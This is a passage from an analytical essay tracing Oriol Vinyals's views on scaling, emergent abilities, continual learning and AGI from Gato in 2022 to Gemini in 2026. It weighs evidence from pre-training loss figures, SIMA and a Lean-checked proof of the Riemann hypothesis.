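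But Vinyals also recalled that in the same period his team at Google was using about eight graphics processors, which was a lot at the time. Researchers in Montreal had fewer, and he thought this was why they came up with attention, the mechanism that lets a network look back for whichever earlier words are relevant. Transformers rely on it. If he was right, limited computing power led to one of the ideas that made today's scaling possible. This is good evidence that scaling needed new ideas in the past, but it can't show that the field still lacked one in 2022.

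Vinyals disagreed with Sutton more openly about search, which means trying many possible answers and keeping the best. Sutton had named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. Vinyals said his experience with search was "more mixed". Search works in Go because the rules determine who has won, so a program can discard lines of play that lead to defeat. For many other tasks, he said, it isn't clear how a program would identify which attempts to discard.

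He immediately offered a counterexample. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, had combined large models with "a massive amount of search" and reached what he called human level. Earlier that year, the programme for his talk at MIT Technology Review's *Human-like Problem Solving* (2022) had described the method as large transformers with "smart sampling and filtering". AlphaCode writes a great many candidate programs, runs them on each problem's sample inputs, and discards any that give the wrong output. It shows that search can work outside board games, but it relies on the kind of check that Vinyals found missing elsewhere, which supports his view that search depends on having a way to recognise a good answer.

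It isn't clear whether Vinyals had the same doubts about scale before Gato. He discussed scale in December 2021 on the TWIML AI podcast, in an episode titled *Deep Learning, Transformers, and the Consequences of Scale with Oriol Vinyals* (2021). The episode notes list the consequences of the scale reached so far and whether the field would need something other than transformers to advance, but they don't include his answers. They also link to a paper on adding vision to frozen language models, so his interest in reuse predates Flamingo. He also appeared on another podcast, Eye on A.I., in an episode dated 11 May 2022, the day before DeepMind presented Gato. The description mentions DeepMind's "winding road" to AGI, which fits his later caution, though the phrase may be the host's.

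### Why small models are a poor guide

Vinyals co-wrote *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 survey of skills that appear only once a model is large enough. Tay explains in *On Emergence, Scaling and Inductive Bias* that performance on such a skill stays flat as models grow and then suddenly rises, so nobody can predict the skill from smaller models.

Vinyals offered Fridman a tentative explanation. Performance improves smoothly with scale on tasks that take one quick judgement, such as recognising an animal in a photograph. A mathematical word problem takes several steps, and a model may do no better than chance until it can manage enough of them. If a problem has ten steps and a single mistake spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right half the time will solve about 0.1% of such problems. At 80% per step it will solve 11%, and at 95% it will solve 60%. Steady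 improvement on the steps will look like a sudden leap to anyone who checks only the final answers. Vinyals thought that measuring the steps separately might reveal a smoother curve, and he stressed that no theory yet explained any of this.

Vinyals worried that researchers can't always extrapolate from small models to larger ones. Chinchilla's developers had run experiments on smaller models and used the trend to work out how much data a larger one would need, which saved a great deal of computing power. But when smaller models lack a skill, researchers have no trend to extend, and this is more likely on harder benchmarks. Researchers can therefore answer some questions about network design only by building large networks. He seems to have added that, luckily, progress on simpler tests was so far carrying over to harder ones, though the transcript has "not seeing" where the sense requires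 "now seeing".

This weakens arguments on both sides of the dispute over Gato. The missing link between text and games might appear in a network a hundred times larger, and critics can't rule that out by pointing to failures in small models. But de Freitas relied on extrapolation even more than the critics did, because "The Game is Over!" was a claim about abilities no existing model had. If hard skills appear unpredictably, nobody could know from Gato's curves that the remaining ones would appear at all.

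### What he expected to happen

When Vinyals spoke of AGI, he mostly meant breadth. He told Fridman that specialised programs had reached "101% performance" in Go, chess and StarCraft, and that the next step might be a single system that managed 20% across "quote unquote all tasks". By this measure, a mediocre general system is progress, which helps explain why he valued Gato despite its scores. Researchers could also measure that progress easily by comparing the general system with existing specialised programs.

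His most specific forecast was about StarCraft. He had led AlphaStar, a project whose system learned the game through specialised training. He described "a pretty drastic hope" that in five years people could teach StarCraft to a model after its main training, by talking to it, showing it examples of good play and giving it the Wikipedia page. The model might play a game and then ask how it had done. He didn't expect it to match AlphaStar. Shortly afterwards he extended the period to between five and ten years, or 2027 to 2032.

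He was unsure how anyone would do it. One possibility was prompting, which he compared to nearest neighbour, one of the simplest methods in machine learning. To classify a new photograph, a nearest-neighbour program finds the most similar photograph in a labelled collection and copies its label. Users can add examples to the collection without retraining the program. A prompted model can also use new examples without retraining, but it compares them in a far more sophisticated way. Another possibility was to adjust the model's weights slightly for each new task. Either way, the lesson would be far too long for a 2,000-word memory, so the forecast required progress on one of the gaps he had named.

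Fridman also asked whether AI would reach human level in Vinyals's lifetime and go far beyond it. Vinyals was "definitely convinced" about human level and said only that going beyond was possible. He thought models could reach human level through imitation, because people have left so many records of what they do. To surpass people, he thought a model would need reinforcement learning "and other things". Winning provides the reward in Go, but he wasn't sure anyone could define a reward for being better than humans in general, and said this part was "not so clear in my lifetime".

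Vinyals could be confident about imitation and still doubt that scale was enough. Gato learned by imitation, and a larger Gato would too, but researchers could also use imitation to train a network with a new kind of memory. He could also consistently believe that a couple of breakthroughs were needed and that they would come within a few decades.

The argument from imitation has a weakness, which is that a record of people doing their jobs shows what they do once they are competent, but much less of how they became competent. A model that copied it perfectly might still lack the ability to learn a new job, which is part of what people mean by human-level intelligence. Imitation would lead to human-level intelligence only if it also taught the model to learn, or if someone solved the problem of learning after deployment.

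Vinyals's public forecast had changed little by the end of the year. On 3 December 2022, El País quoted him in a headline as saying that "our generation" would see AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence, whereas in July he had been sure only that AI would equal it.

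## Vinyals's later remarks and how scaling has fared since

Ilya Sutskever, whom de Freitas had declared right in 2022, qualified his faith in scale two years later. He, Vinyals and Quoc Le had won an award at the NeurIPS conference for a paper they wrote in 2014, and Sutskever spoke at the ceremony in Vancouver on 13 December 2024. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024). CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training* reproduces his reason, which is that computing power keeps growing but data doesn't, because "we have but one internet". His argument is about data, which is only one ingredient of scaling, and the words "as we know it" leave room for pre-training that finds new data or learns more from existing data.

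Vinyals was also cautious in a podcast interview that Google DeepMind released the day before the talk. The Decoder's *DeepMind Vice President sees AI on the brink of a fundamental shift* reports that he thought scaling was getting harder, because training data was limited and improvements took exponentially more effort. DeepMind was exploring video and synthetic data (data that models generate) to get around the shortage. Wallstreetcn's *Google Gemini head explains* (2024) adds that he considered an accumulation of innovations crucial to each new model. The episode notes for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.0 and the evolution of agentic AI with Oriol Vinyals* (2024) describe two steps of training, imitation in pre-training and reinforcement learning in post-training. In 2022 he had thought that a model would need reinforcement learning to surpass people, and by 2024 it was a standard part of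 training.

### "No walls in sight"

He sounded much more cheerful on 18 November 2025, the day Google released Gemini 3. In a post on X he credited the model's gains to better pre-training and better post-training. He rejected the popular belief that scaling was over, called the jump from Gemini 2.5 as big as any his team had seen, and saw "no walls in sight" for pre-training. Post-training was "a total greenfield", with a lot of room for better algorithms. (The post places the talk with Sutskever and Le at NeurIPS 2025, but that conference hadn't met yet.)

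A week later, Sutskever argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, 2025) that an era of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and that the field now needed new ideas. He and Vinyals, his old collaborator, seem to have swapped positions on scale since Vinyals called Sutskever's belief in it controversial.

They differed more in tone than in substance. "No walls" is compatible even with Vinyals's own earlier remark about exponential effort. If every tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's errors by a fifth, three such increases cut the errors roughly in half but require a thousand times the original computing power. The errors can keep falling this way without hitting a wall, though each step requires ten times as much computing power as the last.

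Vinyals also didn't write that scale was enough. Better pre-training can come from more computing power, cleaner data or a better network design, and he didn't say in the post how much each contributed. He explicitly called for new methods in post-training. He had therefore not moved from "possibly not sufficient", though his confidence that scaling would keep producing gains had changed.

He also had an obvious interest in saying so, since he was a vice president at Google DeepMind and led Gemini with Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer. His product announcement contained no figures that an outsider could check. His admissions about what Gemini still can't do deserve more weight, and he made several of them the following spring.

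### The interviews of May 2026

Vinyals's fullest later remarks are in an interview with Jacob Effron, recorded the day after Google's I/O conference. According to the episode page of Unsupervised Learning's *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*, Vinyals thinks AGI may have arrived already "in some meaningful sense", although people keep raising the standard for it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a translation, *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), with an editors' summary that gives his reasoning. Many people shown today's models seven years ago would have said that AGI had arrived. By today's standards, the models lack the most important piece, the ability to keep learning from real experience.

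Both accounts are other people's summaries, so the exact strength of "in some meaningful sense" is uncertain. But the thought fits Vinyals's earlier views. In 2022 he had pictured progress as a single system that managed 20% across all tasks, and a current model easily meets that standard. If AGI means the full range of intellectual work that people do, a system that can't learn a job by doing it falls short. Vinyals had never cared much for the label. Buteau, who collects short quotations from podcasts, quotes him offering a "contrarian view" in August 2024: "I'm not sure it matters that we achieved AGI". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, evidently means something more demanding by the term, since he told Axios in *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner.

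Vinyals had left open with Fridman whether a model should change its weights as people teach it. By the time he spoke to Effron, he preferred to handle memory with something like a file system, in which the model keeps notes about a user or a project and looks them up later. Training separate weights for each user would be impractical for a service with so many users. Keeping notes avoids the problem of learning after deployment but doesn't solve it. A model can look up what happened last week, but it's less clear that it can gain a skill that takes practice by reading notes.

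Rich Sutton wants the other solution. His new company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents whose networks never stop learning, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He estimates that language models make up roughly a quarter of intelligence. Networks that keep training tend to lose old skills as they gain new ones, but Sutton considers this problem "totally curable". So Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", doesn't think anyone has found the right method to scale yet.

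The leaders of Gemini also spoke together at I/O. The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, has the speakers mixed up in places (the same joke about having twins is attributed first to Vinyals and then to Shazeer). According to the transcript, Koray Kavukcuoglu had expected more progress by now on continual learning, which is learning that continues after training. Another speaker, apparently Shazeer, estimated that people learn a thousand times more efficiently than language models, since a person might hear a billion words in a lifetime and a model trains on trillions. Asked about a model that would run by itself for 30 days, Vinyals seems to have replied that it would take memory systems, continual learning and better hardware, two of which were on his list of gaps in 2022.

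Vinyals came closer to de Freitas's view when he discussed Gemini Omni, a model Google had just announced. It can generate and edit video, and its scenes stay consistent as objects turn or leave the frame. Engineers had once tried to build in that consistency by hand. In the version of his remarks that Buteau quotes, Vinyals said the abilities were now emerging "just by training at scale and mixing all the data". He added that this would have seemed almost impossible a few years earlier. This is a good example of the Bitter Lesson, but it concerns only one ability, and Vinyals also said that the team had to get the recipes right.

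### Whether the missing transfer appeared

Gato had shown little sign that training on text helped it play games, or that training on one game helped it play others, and it played Atari worse than a network trained only on Atari. SIMA, DeepMind's next generalist game player, reversed that pattern. It follows written instructions in 3D video games using a keyboard and mouse (SIMA Team, *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, 2024). Agents trained on many games did better than agents trained on one. On average, an agent played a game left out of its training nearly as well as an agent trained only on that game.

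Its successor, SIMA 2, came out in November 2025 and was built around a Gemini model. DeepMind reported that it could apply what it had learned about mining in one game to harvesting in another. This is much closer to the synergy Vinyals had hoped for. But the games are all set in 3D worlds and use the same controls, so they resemble one another more than a chat resembles *Boxing*. SIMA also trained on actions paired with instructions in words, which was more or less what Vinyals had proposed for Gato. The improvement could therefore come from Gemini's size, the better data, or both.

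In the translation by 凤凰网, Vinyals says that his team has seen learning in one modality help another, but that he isn't sure images and video have had their "GPT moment", in which a model watches all the video there is, with no text, and comes to understand the world as well as a language model does. Developers still rely on captions to connect words and images, as in his earlier example of the word "cat" and the picture of a cat, and captioned material is much scarcer. He describes learning without captions as early research that his team probably can't simply scale up, though he isn't sure that AGI requires it.

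His other example was touch. Picking up an object takes precise vision and force, and the models have no data on how an object feels in the hand. Gato had stacked blocks in 2022, but four years later he still saw grasping as a gap that might need some creativity and research.

He was more positive about post-training. Unsupervised Learning summarises his view that training on narrow domains such as mathematics and code generalises surprisingly well. It also notes that reinforcement learning for language models runs short of data, which game-playing programs never did because a program that plays Go, for example, can generate new games indefinitely.

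### Learning a new game from instructions

Vinyals's forecast that people could teach StarCraft to a trained model isn't due until 2027 at the earliest, but the obstacle he worried about most has shrunk because context windows have grown. Gemini 1.5, which Google announced in February 2024, could take in a million tokens, about a thousand times as many as Gato. The Gemini Team tested it on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, by putting a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences into the window. The model learned from this material without any change to its weights, and translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

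Playing a game well also takes practice. Vinyals had imagined a model that plays once and then asks how it did, and SIMA 2 has a version of this. After its initial training on human play, it can try tasks in an unfamiliar game, with Gemini setting the tasks and scoring the attempts. DeepMind then uses the recordings to train a better version. The learning therefore happens between versions, and the agent has only a short memory while it plays. Vinyals told Effron that he still cares most about the ability to learn new rules and improve through experience, which suggests he considers the problem unsolved.

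In 2022 he called it a fundamental gap that each new model starts again from random weights, and that gap has probably narrowed as well. At I/O he said that each small Gemini Flash model matches or beats the previous generation's larger Pro model because the team distils a strong teacher network into a smaller student. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) infers from published curves that OpenAI and Anthropic now often continue pre-training existing networks, though that is an outsider's guess.

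### Computing power against methods

Late in 2026 two laboratories published figures on pre-training loss that bear directly on how much scale has contributed. This loss is the penalty a model incurs when it predicts text it has never seen, so lower is better. Gato's training formula used the same kind of penalty. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released his company's figures in November. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and about seven times as fast after that. Raschka (2026) reached the conclusion stated in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

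This supports Vinyals's "no walls" claim better than his own post did, but it is one company's measurement on code from its own codebase. Loss also falls when researchers improve the data or the algorithms, so a sudden acceleration doesn't show that more computing power alone caused it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pre-training loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, sets out his comparison of OpenAI models, using Anthropic's index of overall capability:

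| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text much better than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Three of Anthropic's Sonnet models had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Looking only at pre-training would have missed most of the progress in these cases.

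Pachocki, however, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that pre-training has already produced. The table can't rule this out, because every model in it had a strong pre-trained network for reinforcement learning to work on. It does show that the harnessing matters a great deal, since better text prediction alone would have given the field GPT-4.5 but not o3.

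The timing of the improvements also suggests that methods mattered. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on a similar index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suspects that Anthropic adopted the same technique later. If so, each company sped up when it adopted the technique. But large-scale reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing power, so the technique was partly a new way to use it.

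Overall, Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, an Anthropic employee confirmed that this figure includes post-training. Kavukcuoglu's remark at I/O, if it was his, also supports this view: current models "aren't actually that much bigger" than those of three or four years ago. Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which algorithms work.

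In October, Google DeepMind gave a different explanation for its own model, crediting Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The two accounts don't contradict each other, because Kaplan was explaining several years of growth and Google was explaining one model's departure from its trend. Both companies were describing their own success, and outsiders can check little of it.

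Epoch AI, a research group, tries to divide the credit statistically, by combining capability scores with estimates of the compute behind each model. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Any such division is difficult because some methods work better at larger scales. Their share of the credit then depends on whether they are counted before or after scale, and the history doesn't settle which order is right. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. In the example, the design is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.1 in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations and by 4 in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. A laboratory that moves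 from the smaller run to the larger one and adopts the design ends up with the equivalent of 400,000 times its original compute. Counting the design first credits it with a factor of 1.1 and scale with the rest, while counting scale first credits scale with a factor of 100,000 and the design with a factor of 4.

Distillation raises the same problem. Each new Flash model is a small network that does what only a large one could do before, but it learned from a large network that had to be trained first, so the improvement doesn't come from method alone.

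### Marcus's verdict and the Riemann hypothesis

Marcus had meanwhile declared the argument over. In a Fortune column of February 2025, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), he wrote that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI, though it "may be part of the solution". He quoted de Freitas's tweet as far as "compute efficient" and replaced the rest with "[etc]". This left out the tweet's mention of smarter memory and innovative data, which Marcus had acknowledged in 2022, and made de Freitas seem more committed to size alone than he was. After NeurIPS in December 2025, Marcus went further in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, writing, "I said it would never work. It didn't." His evidence was that prominent researchers, including Sutton, had voiced doubts about the current approach, that most companies saw little return on their spending, and that models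 remained unreliable.

Eleven months later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Anthropic's model Claude then outpaced him. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Marcus's description of the AI companies' progress in the Fortune column as "mild improvements" no longer holds.

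His claim about scale is harder to judge. No laboratory tested pure scaling to its limit, because they all adopted reinforcement learning, which improved models more for the same resources. GPT-4.5 comes closest to a test in Kaplan's figures, and it improved on its predecessor. Marcus is right that nobody reached AGI by scale alone, but the companies abandoned that experiment before it could fail. The Riemann proof can't vindicate the slogan either, because Claude had been trained with reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, and it worked with a mathematician and a proof checker.

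Both sides can cite the proof checker, Lean, as support. It is a symbolic system of the kind Marcus wanted to combine with neural networks, and Claude used it as a tool, which is how De Freitas had said large networks would use symbols. The network needed no built-in theory of how people reason, which counts against Marcus's insistence in 2022 that AGI would have to draw on one.

In February 2025 Vinyals conceded that extra reasoning time helped in mathematics and code, where developers can generate plenty of verified data, but he doubted that the gains would carry over to the open-ended world. The proof shows that the gains in mathematics went much further than he can have expected. It is little evidence either way on whether they will carry over, because hardly any task outside mathematics and software has a checker that rejects every wrong step.
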